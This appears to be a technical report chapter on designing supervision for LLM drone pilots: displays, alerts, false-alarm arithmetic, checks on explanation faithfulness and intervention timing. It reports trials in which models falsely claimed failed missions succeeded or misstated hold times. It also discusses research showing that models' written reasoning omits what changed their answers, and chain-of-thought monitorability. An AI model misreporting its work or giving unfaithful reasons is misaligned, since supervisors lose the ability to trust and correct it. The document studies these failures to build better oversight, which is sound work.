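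Endsley's levels describe the person's knowledge. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, turned them into requirements for what an automated agent's display should reveal. Their work for the US Army Research Laboratory predates LLM pilots, but the model applies to them easily:

- **Level 1** covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions, such as "flying to panel 12 of row 7".
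- **Level 2** covers the reasoning behind those actions and the constraints on them, such as a closed access road.
- **Level 3** covers the predicted outcome, the likelihood of success and the uncertainty, such as "31% battery at the pad, give or take 4%".

Endsley's levels build on each other, but a display does not always need all three kinds of information. Chen and colleagues note that when time is short, showing the proposed action and its predicted outcome may be enough.

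With an LLM pilot, most of this information can come from sources other than the model. The autopilot and the server's log supply the state and the current command, ordinary software can calculate the battery level at the pad, and the server can list the limits it enforces. Only the reasoning has to come from the model, and the reasoning it gives may not be what produced the decision.

When a display shows that a system is unreliable, the supervisor should trust the system less. Chen and colleagues call trust *calibrated* when it matches the system's reliability. In their classification of a supervisor's decisions, accepting a good plan is a *correct acceptance* and overriding a bad one is a *correct rejection*. The errors are overriding a good plan, accepting a bad one, and rightly rejecting a bad plan but replacing it with another bad one. A supervisor who notices that a drone is in the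 wrong row and hurriedly sends it across the road makes the last error.

### What experiments with several vehicles found

Mercado and colleagues tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Participants commanded a mixed group of unmanned vehicles through a computer. For every mission, a software agent recommended a preferred plan and an alternative. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of the eight missions at each level, the agent was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence.

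Performance, trust and perceived usability rose with each increase in transparency. Workload and response time did not increase, although earlier research had found that better decisions took people more effort and time. The errors in the experiment are relevant to drones because a model that has no information about the maintenance crane is wrong for a similar reason. The supervisor can correct it only if the display shows what the model plans to do near the crane.

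Later studies mostly agree that transparency helps people use good advice, but they disagree about whether it helps people reject bad advice, which matters more to a supervisor. In their review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2024), van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir describe a study in which people with greater transparency accepted more good advice and rejected more bad advice. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, however, people with high transparency accepted more good advice than people with medium transparency but did not reject more bad advice.

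Workload results differ too. In the same experiment, high transparency lowered workload and sped up correct decisions. The likely explanation is that the experiment presented information as icons and graphics, while most other studies used text, which takes longer to read. In the research on ship collision avoidance in van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, transparency affected situation awareness and performance but not workload.

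In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, also telling some participants whether the automation was "somewhat" or "highly" confident did not help overall. When its confidence was lower, they rejected more bad advice but accepted less good advice and decided more slowly. Transparency improved every outcome the study measured, but the study did not measure situation awareness, so participants may have made better choices without understanding the whole situation better.

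In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues separated the extra information from the recommendation. The information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it, although they had expected it to help most when people received no recommendation. This is a reason for a drone display to show the result of a comparison ("target outside the approved row") beside the coordinates, rather than leave the supervisor to work it out.

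These experiments support graphics over text and conclusions over raw data, but they are weaker evidence about noticing trouble in flight. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, whose task is typical of this research, 73 students each chose the better of two vehicles in 150 missions. Participants in such tasks know that every mission needs a decision, whereas a supervisor watching a routine inspection has to notice when one is needed. The agent in Mercado and colleagues' experiment was also wrong in 37.5% of missions, often enough to keep participants suspicious, while a good LLM pilot may fly for a week without a mistake.

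### Why the model's own report cannot serve as an instrument

The DroneServer trials are the best evidence against relying on a chat window in which the model describes the flight, even though that is the easiest display to build. Of the 123 trials that failed, models reported 62, about half, to the operator as successes.

Most success reports were nevertheless true, which makes the false ones harder to catch. The models falsely claimed success 62 times. If they had also claimed success in all 914 trials that passed, 6.4% of their claims would have been false. The real share is at least that high, because some trials passed when the model refused to fly.

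In the 20 trials where the model moved on too early, it treated a command's acceptance as its completion. The function that sends the drone to a point returns success as soon as the aircraft accepts the command, although the function's description includes an instruction to check for arrival. The model ended all 20 trials by claiming success.

A supervisor who looked only at the end of such a flight would have had trouble finding the mistake, because a drone that turns back after 20 of the required 60 metres lands at the launch point with its motors off, just as it would after a complete flight. The display therefore needs to record how close the aircraft came to each target.

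The server caused many of the other false reports. In 30 of the 62 trials, the model repeated a success message that the server had written. One defect affected 16 trials, in which the server accepted a mission and reported progress although the aircraft never flew the route. In 10 of those, the model repeated the server's false report of completion. Even after the message was repaired, some aircraft on PX4 took off and climbed but never left the launch point.

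The remaining 32 false claims were the models' own errors. In the clearest case, a model wrongly reported that the mission was complete in the same message that correctly gave the drone's position as 1,209 metres from the launch point.

Models did much better when the software showed them the error. In 18 trials across six categories of failure, the model could plainly see the error, and none of those trials produced a false claim of success. On ArduPilot, models also completed 46 of the 67 ordinary missions in which the server rejected a call or a call failed. Better feedback to the model should therefore reduce false reports, but it would not replace independent telemetry, because the model can still misread the feedback.

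Unclear function descriptions caused another kind of false report. Some models used `hold_position` to wait, although the function only orders the aircraft to stay where it is and returns immediately. They reported holding for about ten seconds when the holds had lasted between 2.6 and 5.1 seconds.

### Let the component that holds the mission report on it

Ramos Silva and Burke conclude from these failures that, as a general rule, the component that holds the state of the mission must also report its status. In the failed trials, the full mission existed only in the text the model was working from. The server held only one leg at a time, yet its functions returned phrases such as "mission complete". Neither the model nor the server could reliably compare the whole task with the whole flight.

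A server that holds the complete mission can make that comparison. In DroneServer's managed missions, the model starts the mission and receives an identification number in under a second. The server then tracks the mission through plan checking, upload, arming, running and completion, and rejects any phase change that should be impossible. The supervisor's screen can read this status directly from the server.

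The solar-farm company would still have to define completion precisely. It could count a row as complete only when the drone has come within 2 metres of every planned camera position and the server has received a photograph from each one. The flight would be complete when every row is complete and the drone has landed on the pad and stopped its motors. Software can check all of these conditions without input from the model.

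In the long surveys, the model supervised the mission instead and had to monitor a route of sixteen waypoints to the end. Each of the nine models had one trial, and only three passed. One of those passes depended on a higher limit on exchanges between model and server, which the researchers had raised from 90 to 150 after some flights. Three passes in nine are compatible with a true pass rate from about 12% to 65%, by the statistical interval used in the study.

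The server tracked the scripted surveys, and they continued after the script's program was gone. This comparison supports keeping the mission on the server, but it does not show that server tracking caused the difference, because these surveys also used a script instead of the model and there were only a few flights.

### Readings that look right and are wrong

The rule about reporting applies to safety monitors too. On the ArduPilot version that returned 77.0 for a battery at 77%, a screen that printed "77%" would have looked normal even though the low-battery monitor was useless. The display should therefore show the reading the monitor uses, next to the level that triggers it.

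The company can find this fault on the ground. With the propellers off and the battery at 77%, it raises the return limit to 90% and checks that the monitor reacts. A monitor with the unit error would compare 77.0 with 0.90 and do nothing. Ramos Silva and Burke have added an automatic test that covers both conventions.

They also found the opposite fault, where the server could invent an estimate of 10% for an uncalibrated battery, low enough to make a refusal to fly seem reasonable. A missing reading should be shown as missing, because an invented number can mislead both the model and the supervisor.

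Sensor errors can also make telemetry wrong. On the real ArduPilot quadcopter, the height reading rose falsely by 0.5 to 0.9 metres for each degree the heated barometer cooled. Five degrees of cooling could therefore produce an error of 2.5 to 4.5 metres, in a cage with a permitted ceiling of 3 metres. On the PX4 aircraft, the height estimate drifted while the armed drone waited on the ground, and the error persisted in flight. If the aircraft has a second height sensor, the screen can reveal such errors by showing both readings and the difference between them.

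### Setting the alerts

Nobody can compare every command with every reading, least of all for four drones. The server can store what each accepted command should achieve and alert the supervisor when the telemetry does not match. For the solar farm, the alerts might start like this:

| Alert | What the server compares | Example trigger | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off the row | Position with the approved row | More than 4 metres away for 3 seconds | Hold the drone and sound an alarm |
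| No progress | Distance to the target over time | Less than 2 metres closer after 10 seconds of a move | Show a notice |
| Command too early | New command with arrival at the last target | A new command more than 2 metres short | Refuse new movement, but accept a return and show a notice |
| False completion | Model's report with the server's record | "Row finished" with photographs missing | Mark the report as unconfirmed |
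| Heights disagree | Barometer with laser | More than 3 metres apart for 3 seconds | Sound an alarm |
| Silence | Age of telemetry and of the last model decision | 3 seconds for telemetry, 15 for the model | Block new movement and sound an alarm |

The heights alert does not trigger a hold, because the hold might depend on the faulty sensor. Its 3-metre limit has to allow for the laser measuring to the top of a panel one moment and to the ground the next. The 15-second limit suits a model that normally decides in under three seconds, and a slower model would need a longer limit.

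An alert threshold should come from recordings of normal flights. Suppose the drones' sideways distance from the planned line follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.8 metres. A limit of 2.4 metres, or three standard deviations, would trigger about three false alerts in a 20-minute flight with one reading per second, because 0.27% of the 1,200 readings would exceed it. A limit of 4 metres, or five standard deviations, would almost eliminate false alerts and, if the rows are 6 metres apart, still catch a drone that had moved to the next row.

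Real gusts cause more large deviations than a normal distribution predicts, so the recordings have to include windy days. The three-second wait also delays the alarm, and at 3 metres a second the drone may travel another 9 metres in that time.

The model and the alert should use the same definition of arrival. DroneServer's monitoring function treated a drone within 20 metres of its target as having arrived, while the scoring software originally required 15. A model could therefore receive confirmation of arrival and still fail the trial. Ramos Silva and Burke changed the scoring threshold to 20 metres. On a solar farm, where a drone 20 metres from its target could be three rows away, the model and the alert would both need a much smaller threshold.

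### How many alarms will be false

If real faults are rare, even an accurate alarm sounds mostly on fault-free flights. Let *p* be the share of flights with a real fault, *d* the share of those faults that the alarm detects, and *f* the share of fault-free flights on which it sounds. The share of alarms that are real is then *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The table applies this formula to 10,000 flights and an alarm that detects 95% of faults.

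| Flights with a real fault | False alarm on 5% of good flights | False alarm on 0.5% of good flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 950 real, 450 false (32% false) | 950 real, 45 false (5% false) |
| 1 in 100 | 95 real, 495 false (84% false) | 95 real, about 50 false (34% false) |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 10 real, 500 false (98% false) | about 10 real, 50 false (84% false) |

At a fault rate of 1 in 100, five out of six alerts would be false, so a supervisor who dismissed them all would usually be right. In an experiment like that of Mercado and colleagues, with errors in 37.5% of missions, only 8% of alerts from the same alarm would be false. People may therefore trust an alarm in the laboratory but stop trusting it in service, even if its accuracy has not changed.

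Chen and colleagues say a high false-alarm rate is the most likely reason people stop using automation they should use. They distinguish *compliance*, acting when an alarm sounds, from *reliance*, taking no precautions while it is silent. A supervisor can dismiss a real alarm or wrongly assume that silence means all is well. The second mistake is close to complacency, and reducing false alarms does not prevent it.

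Whether a supervisor can tolerate a given false-alarm rate depends on the number of flights, the number of alerts and the time each check takes. If four drones make six flights each per day, one alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate sounds falsely about 1.2 times a day. If one flight in 100 has a fault, the alarm also catches a real fault every four or five days. A supervisor can tolerate that if each check takes ten seconds. But if all six alerts in the earlier table had the same 5% rate, they would produce about seven false alerts a day, and each new alert would add more.

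A second, independent check can reduce false alarms. Suppose it confirms 95% of the real alarms but only 10% of the false ones. At a fault rate of 1 in 100, 10,000 flights would then produce about 90 real alarms and 50 false ones, instead of 95 and 495, though about five more faults would be missed. A laser can provide such a check on the barometer, but a second calculation from the same barometer reading cannot.

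The response should also depend on how likely the alarm is to be wrong. The server can order a hold automatically when the drone leaves its row, provided that no other aircraft is approaching, because a needless hold does little harm. An unnecessary motor cut, however, means losing the drone. Events that need no immediate action, such as an unconfirmed report, should appear silently beside the drone's name, with sound used only when the supervisor may have to act.

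### A display for the solar farm

Ludwig and colleagues gave COLA's operator a view of each aircraft's telemetry and progress, a map of planned and flown routes, and a chat history where the operator could open the exact prompts and model outputs. The solar-farm company could use a similar layout but keep the model's messages visibly separate from the measurements.

All four drones would stay on the map and in a narrow status list. Selecting one would open its details without hiding alarms from the other three. For drone 2, the supervisor might see this:

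| Item | Example | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Drone, flown path, approved row, current target, predicted stopping point | Lets the supervisor see a wrong direction before reading any numbers |
| Height and speed | 15.1 m by barometer, 14.8 m by laser; 3 m/s; 0.4 s old | Reveals a faulty height sensor and old data |
| Current task | Flying to panel 12 of 40; 11 photographed | Reports progress from the server's record |
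| Next | Panel 13, then the rest of row 7; about 6 minutes left | Gives time to object before the next movement |
| Match with plan | Target inside approved row; drone 0.6 m from the line | Replaces a comparison that the supervisor would otherwise make mentally |
| Control | LLM pilot; Guided mode; last command 2 s ago | Prevents two people, or a person and the model, from each assuming the other is flying |
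| Battery | 61% now, 43% expected at the pad; monitor acts at 25% and 10% | Puts the prediction and the monitor's limits on one scale |
| Ways to stop | Server link answered 0.6 s ago, direct link 0.3 s ago; position fix good | Confirms that an override can reach the autopilot and that a hold should work |
| Hold, Return and Land buttons | Always in the same place, each labelled with the drone's number | Saves searching for a control and reduces the risk of stopping the wrong aircraft |
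| Model's message | "Row 7 finished" – not confirmed, 29 photographs missing | Keeps a claim from passing as a measurement |
| Alert line | "Completion report does not match server record", 4 s ago | States the mismatch, so that the supervisor knows what to check first |

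## Making the model's decisions legible and checking its explanations

Telemetry shows a supervisor that a drone has left its row, but it seldom shows why. The supervisor can watch the drone's motion and compare it with the plan, if the system has one. They can also read the stated reason, usually a sentence or two that the model writes for them. Some models also produce *written reasoning*, a longer text in which they work through the problem before answering.

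The supervisor can rely more on the aircraft's motion and its plan than on the model's stated reason and written reasoning. The motion has happened regardless of what anyone writes about it, and software can hold the aircraft to the plan. The other two are only text from the model, which can be fluent and still wrong.

### Reading the goal from the motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. The two can conflict. For example, a drone that flies straight to the right-hand one of two neighbouring targets is predictable, but for much of the flight an onlooker can hardly tell which target it is heading for.

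*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) gives a formula for how an observer guesses a robot's destination. It assumes that people expect a robot to move efficiently, keeping the cost of its path, such as its length, low. For each possible destination, the observer considers how much the movement so far has reduced the lowest possible cost of the remaining path. With two destinations, A and B, let *a* be the reduction for A, *b* the reduction for B, and *p* the probability the observer gave to A before the robot moved. The probability of A is then *p*e^*a* / (*p*e^*a* + (1 − *p*)e^*b*). The cost of the path already flown drops out because it is the same for both destinations.

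Suppose a drone has two possible targets 40 metres ahead, A 10 metres to the left and B 10 metres to the right, and it is flying to B. Every 5 metres of distance counts as one unit. Halfway along the straight line to B, the drone is 20.6 metres closer to B and 16.2 metres closer to A than when it started, so *b* is 4.1 and *a* is 3.2. The table compares the straight line with a path that first goes to a point 20 metres ahead and 10 metres to the right.

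| Path to B | Total length | Probability of B halfway, with no prior expectation | Probability of B halfway, if the observer was 90% sure of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 41.2 m | 71% | 21% |
| Swings right first | 42.4 m | 84% | 37% |

The last column is closer to a supervisor's real situation. The supervisor has approved a flight to A, and a drone that flies smoothly to B gives them little reason to change their mind. By the same formula, a supervisor who was 90% sure of A would not think B was the more likely target until the straight flight was almost four-fifths complete.

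Dragan and Srinivasa tested the idea with people recruited online, who watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot or a human reaching for one of two objects. Viewers stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, and earlier correct answers scored higher. The average score was 6.75 for legible paths and 5.73 for predictable ones, while random guessing would have scored 2.5. The difference between the two kinds of path is statistically significant but small. For the two-armed robot, the direct path matched viewers' expectations no better than the legible one, because viewers had different ideas of how such a machine would move.

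Exaggeration also stopped helping after a point. In a follow-up with 90 people, those who saw a strongly exaggerated path were less confident of the robot's goal than those who saw a moderately exaggerated one, and more likely to believe it was heading for neither object. A supervisor who saw a drone swerve that widely might well order it to hold.

Dragan and Srinivasa mention that other researchers have used their results to plan legible quadrotor flight, but two of their findings limit how useful legible paths would be at the solar farm. When several goals are side by side, the most legible path to the middle one is the direct path, so the drone can't swerve to show that it is heading for row 7 rather than a row on either side. Near an obstacle, their method can make the goal clear by pushing the path closer to the obstacle than people expect, which is not worth the risk beside a crane.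 The active target on the supervisor's map is a better guide to where the drone is going. A quadcopter can also turn its nose towards the target before it moves, which adds no distance to the flight.

### Plans that a person can check

If the supervisor can read the plan and the aircraft has to follow it, the supervisor can learn the aircraft's goal before take-off instead of inferring it late from the aircraft's motion.

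Suppose the supervisor types "Photograph rows 7 and 9, stay off the road, and come back if it gets windy". The model plans to photograph rows 7 to 9 and sets the wind limit at 12 metres a second, although the company's limit is 8. The form of the plan partly determines whether the supervisor notices either mistake.

| Form of plan | Errors it exposes | Errors it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Route drawn on a map | Wrong place, an extra row, a road crossing | Conditions such as the wind limit; often the height |
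| List of steps | Missing, unnecessary or misordered steps | Where the steps lead; what happens if one fails |
| Short program | Wrong limits, wrong units, a loop that never ends | Almost everything, if the reader cannot read code |
| Behaviour tree | A missing response to a failure, or responses in the wrong order of priority | Wrong coordinates; details in a large tree |
| Paraphrase of the instruction | A misunderstood word or an unstated assumption | Any difference between the paraphrase and the actual commands |

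A *behaviour tree* is a branching diagram of tasks and conditions that the software works through repeatedly. One branch might read "if the wind is above the limit, return; otherwise photograph the next panel". Behaviour trees suit supervision during flight because the display can highlight the active branch.

In the example, the map shows the extra row at a glance but doesn't show the wind limit. The program gives the limit as 12, which helps only a reader who knows that it should be 8. A paraphrase ("I will photograph rows 7, 8 and 9, and return if the wind exceeds 12 metres a second") shows both mistakes in one sentence. But the model writes the paraphrase, and it could write "rows 7 and 9" while its commands cover all three. The supervisor therefore needs the paraphrase and the map together, and ordinary software has to draw the map from the commands that the server has stored.

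Software can also write the paraphrase. In COLA, which Ludwig and colleagues flew with three aircraft, the model turns an order such as "yellow come home, reassign 25-28 to blue" into a structured record with two function calls. A simple program could turn that record back into "Yellow returns. Blue takes waypoints 25, 26, 27 and 28." If the model had read "25-28" as only waypoints 25 and 28, the operator would see the mistake before either aircraft turned.

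Small models write long plans, which are harder for a supervisor to check because a dangerous step is easier to overlook among unnecessary ones. *VerifyLLM* (2025) analysed plans for 71 instructions from five models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, small enough to suit an onboard computer. The plans left out necessary actions, put others in the wrong order and contained on average 7 to 10 unnecessary actions. One automatic method for tidying the plans added still more unnecessary actions and ordering errors. Larger models probably do better.

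A plan can also match an instruction and still be inadequate because the instruction was incomplete. In *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning* (2025), people asked in ordinary words for changes to a robot's task, and a language model rewrote the robot's behaviour tree. Users caught incoherent changes and rated three of the model's outputs unsatisfactory. But one user was only partly satisfied with a tree that matched the request, probably because it lacked two elements that were needed to finish the cleaning but that the request had not mentioned. The supervisor at the solar farm should therefore check the plan against the job as well as against their own instruction.

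A model that decides step by step has no complete plan to show, and it can depart from any plan it writes on request. When a stored plan changes during flight, the display should show only the difference, such as "row 8 removed, return added", because few people will reread forty lines to find what changed.

### Explanations for people who watch several drones

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, studied explanations in a simulated search that involved no language model. The drones changed behaviour by themselves, for instance by flying lower in mist or following a person they had detected, and an explanation appeared on the screen each time.

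Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's first design showed the cause, the response and the changes in speed and height for every event. They showed recordings to 26 students, and 83% could not understand or verify all the events that happened at once. They then moved a brief cause and response, such as "mist detected, flying lower and slower", next to the drone on the map, and showed the full details only when the drone's confidence in its decision was low.

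In the main study, 78 crowd workers each watched one recording of about 90 seconds, and seven people with drone experience watched all five. When two events happened at once, 64% of the workers who received brief explanations understood both, compared with 48% of those who received detailed ones. With about 16 workers per recording, the gap amounts to two or three people, which is weak evidence by itself. The participants' most common complaint, that things happened too fast, also supports brief explanations.

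In one recording, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to track it. Five of the seven experienced participants accepted the false detection. Most crowd workers had looked at the drone's video, or wanted to, but many found it hard to recognise objects in it, so looking at the video did not mean they could verify what it showed.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that the explanations made people more inclined to accept the drones' mistakes, but their study cannot establish this because no group saw recordings without explanations. The study does show that experienced people can miss an error even when they have an explanation with a video beside it.

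The interface worked better when a drone needed manual control. A blinking icon marked the drone, and six of the seven experienced participants noticed it. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend at most four pieces of information per explanation, because participants could correctly report about four details on average. For the solar farm, this suggests a label such as "Returning: battery" beside the drone, with the figures available in one click.

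### Trust rises more easily than error detection

Many studies evaluate explanations by asking people whether they liked them. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) tests a language model's explanations for users of a robotic guide dog by measuring perceived quality and trust. Such ratings are relevant to whether people will use a robot, but they cannot show whether a user would catch a wrong explanation.

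An explanation can also restore trust after a fault. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), a robot did something that lowered participants' trust. The average trust score then recovered to 7.89 among the 19 people who received an explanation, compared with 6.21 among the 19 who did not. If an LLM pilot flies to the wrong row and then apologises convincingly, the supervisor may trust it again before anyone has fixed the cause.

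In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues (2026) measured participants' decisions as well as their opinions. The 57 participants checked alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones after the event, without having to fly an aircraft. One group saw only the system's verdict, another could consult a dashboard with charts of the evidence, and the third could question a language model about the same evidence. Everyone judged the same 20 alerts. The system's verdict was right for 14 of them and wrong for six.

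| Measure | No explanation | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the system | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Kept a correct first answer when the system was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy, but a participant who agreed with every verdict would have scored 70%, because the system was right 14 times in 20. The chat group scored barely higher than that. Much of its gain over the group without explanations probably came from agreeing more often with a system that was usually right.

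That would be a bad trade-off for a supervisor, whose job is to catch the model's mistakes. If an LLM pilot is right 99 times in 100, a person who always agrees with it is also right 99% of the time but catches none of its mistakes. The experiment doesn't prove that a chat window would have this effect in flight, since its participants had no time pressure and were not flying anything. But it is a reason to test a supervision interface separately on cases where the model is wrong, because overall accuracy can hide a failure to catch them.

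In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked participants to judge a language model's answers to science and mathematics questions that they were unlikely to solve themselves. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and each group saw a different kind of text alongside the answers.

| Text shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
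|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument in favour of the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided arguments and written reasoning persuade people without informing them, but their figures support a milder claim. Compared with no explanation, the full written reasoning led people to accept more right answers and about the same share of wrong ones, so it did no measurable harm. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points. Arguments on both sides did best, but the improvement over no explanation was about seven judgements in 100, which could be due to chance with only 25 people per group.

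Participants were poor judges of whether the written reasoning helped them. When they called it helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, although only half of the answers in the study were right.

Preliminary evidence contradicts the idea that a language model's explanations only persuade. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model with a conventional planner on a formal planning problem. The model's explanations helped people judge its plans more accurately but had little effect on trust. The model's revisions to its plans seemed able to raise trust without making people's judgments significantly more accurate.

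An imperfect explanation can also expose a misunderstanding that nothing else on the screen would reveal. If the model writes "returning because the wind is above 12 metres a second", the supervisor learns that the model is using the wrong wind limit, even if it has left out other reasons for turning back.

An explanation is most useful when the supervisor can check it against a source outside the model. The participants who judged exam answers had little to check them against, but a supervisor has the approved plan, telemetry and knowledge of the job. The solar-farm company can require the model to cite the measurement or instruction behind the decision in each reason it gives, and have the server print the recorded value beside it.

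The order of the information may also matter. Nguyen and colleagues suggest features that make people stop and think before they accept an answer. Before take-off, for example, the supervisor could mark the expected rows on a blank map and only then see the model's route. There is no time for this in an urgent turn, when the supervisor needs the target and the hold button first.

### Testing whether the stated reason is the real one

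An explanation is *faithful* if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the decision. It can be unfaithful even if the facts it cites are true. For example, a model might cite a crane ahead as its reason for turning a drone back when it actually turned because it misread a coordinate. Telemetry that confirms the crane was there does not show that it caused the turn.

Researchers test whether a model's explanation is faithful by giving the model the same task twice, with one difference in the input. If the decision changes, the difference must have influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention that difference.

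Anthropic's paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested whether reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, disclose what influenced their answers. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%.

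These figures cover only cases in which the researchers had planted a hint and the hint had changed the answer, so they do not mean that most explanations are false. Both models are also now old. Still, the result shows that a model can write a long and sensible argument that leaves out what changed its answer.

The tester can also run the test in reverse, removing the cause that the explanation names and seeing whether the decision changes. Nguyen and colleagues used a version of this to check the statistical explanations in their study. They replaced up to five of an explanation's highest-ranked features with other realistic values and measured how far the system's confidence in its original verdict fell. If the explanation had named features that did not matter, confidence would hardly have fallen.

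The solar-farm company can run both tests in a simulator before it relies on its model's explanations:

1. Record the complete input to the model at a range of decisions, including turns, returns and refusals.
2. Change one item, such as the battery reading, the wind, or a remark from the supervisor that the client prefers row 9.
3. Run each version several times, because a model can decide differently on identical input.
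4. Where the change clearly alters the decision, check whether the stated reason mentions the changed item.
5. Where the model names a cause, remove that cause and check whether the decision alters.

The company should also test inputs that ought not to matter, such as a comment in a map file. If the comment sends the drone to another row and the model attributes the change to wind, both the decision and the explanation are wrong. The company should be more cautious in interpreting tests that remove a reason the model gave. A drone with a low battery and a crane ahead may have two sufficient reasons to turn back, so removing one would not change the decision even if the explanation was honest.

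Even if the model mentions the change in all 40 cases where it alters the decision, the true rate of omission could still be about 7%. The company should include this test among those it repeats after every model change.

### What the written reasoning adds

The same tests apply to the written reasoning, which may also show that the model intends to get around a limit, even if its message to the supervisor leaves this out. *Monitorability* is how well a person or a program can detect such behaviour by reading the reasoning.

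*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, argues that reading a model's written reasoning is a real but fragile opportunity for oversight. The researchers reasoned that current models need written steps as a kind of working memory on hard enough problems, so part of what drives a decision has to appear in the text. Further training could weaken this link between the text and the decision, particularly if it rewards reasoning for looking acceptable, and models that reason without words would remove it. The researchers asked developers to measure how well their models' reasoning can be monitored and to consider this when releasing them.

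OpenAI said in September 2026 that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. An operator who switches to a more capable model may therefore get reasoning that is less useful for supervision.

None of this evidence comes from flight, and it doesn't establish how often an LLM pilot gives a false reason for a turn. Flight might be easier to monitor than exam questions, because many of the relevant inputs are plain numbers that the server has recorded. But it might be harder, because the argument about working memory applies to difficult problems, and a model hardly needs written steps to decide to fly 60 metres north. It could make that decision without writing any useful reasoning. If the operator switches reasoning off to save time, there is no reasoning to read.

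Even good reasoning can take too long to read during a flight. At 240 words a minute, a supervisor needs 100 seconds to read 400 words, and a drone flying at 3 metres a second travels 300 metres in that time. The text on the screen is also often not the original reasoning. According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary. In Ramos Silva and Burke's design, the program that runs the exchange with the model belongs to the operator, who therefore has a complete record of the messages and function calls, but not of any reasoning the provider doesn't send.

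The model's written reasoning is more useful to an investigator after the flight than to a supervisor during it. A second program can read the reasoning during the flight and raise an alarm if, for example, it includes a way around the geofence. The alarm is useful, but the company should not treat the absence of one as a reason to relax any limit.

### One turn and three explanations

Drone 2 is photographing row 7. After panel 12 of 40, it turns away from the row and flies east. The supervisor sees the turn and, a moment later, a message from the model.

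The server's record shows that the server accepted the model's request to return and that the active target is the launch pad. The battery is at 31%. Ordinary software predicts it will be at 24% at the end of the row, below the 25% at which the server would order the drone home anyway. Before the turn, the drone was 0.6 metres from its planned line, and the autopilot's wind estimate had been steady for several minutes.

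The model might have sent any of these messages:

| Message | What the supervisor can check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Returning to the pad. Battery is 31% and would reach 24% before the row is finished." | Target, battery reading, independent forecast | All three match |
| "Adjusting the route to keep the mission safe." | Nothing, because it names no target and no cause | Neither confirmed nor refuted |
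| "A gust pushed me off the row, so I am going back to its first panel." | Target, distance from the line, wind estimate | All three contradict it |

With any of these messages, the supervisor should first check where the drone is going and whether it may go there. Here, the pad is an approved target and the agreed return route is clear, so the drone can continue. If the target were across the access road, the supervisor should order a hold at once, however convincing the message.

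The message matters more for what the supervisor does next. After the accurate one, the supervisor can change the battery and send the drone back to panel 13. After the vague one, the supervisor should wait until the drone has landed and ask a question such as "Which reading caused the return?" The false one is a reason to take the model off the aircraft, even though the return was sensible. The model may have misread its position or the wind, and it could act on the same mistake over the road.

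Suppose the supervisor received the accurate message. The matching figures confirm the facts in it but not the reason it gives, because the battery would have been at 31% whatever caused the turn. To test the reason, the company can replay the decision in the simulator several times with the battery at 80% and everything else unchanged. If the drone usually continues along the row, the low battery probably caused the return. If it still turns back, something else was enough to cause the turn, and the company should find out what before the next flight.

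## Checking that there is time to intervene, with one aircraft or several

A supervisor who sees a drone turn the wrong way needs a few seconds to understand the turn and order a hold, while the drone keeps flying. The *intervention time budget* is the time between the first sign of trouble and the last moment at which an override still prevents harm. If the supervisor takes longer than that to notice the problem, decide what to do and send the order, even a good display and stop button won't let them prevent the harm.

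### One drone, 60 metres from a boundary

Suppose an LLM pilot fails to turn its drone at the end of a row, and the drone flies on towards a boundary 60 metres away. The delay before the drone starts to brake has six parts, and the times given here are assumed.

| Part of the delay | What happens | Assumed time |
|---|---|---|
| Display | The drone's position reaches the screen | 0.5 s |
| Noticing | The supervisor looks at the right drone and sees that something is wrong | 2.5 s |
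| Understanding | The supervisor works out where the drone is going and that the plan does not include it | 2.0 s |
| Choosing | The supervisor decides on a hold and presses the button | 1.0 s |
| Link | The order reaches the autopilot | 0.5 s |
| Aircraft's response | The autopilot changes mode and the drone tilts to brake | 1.0 s |
| Total | | 7.5 s |

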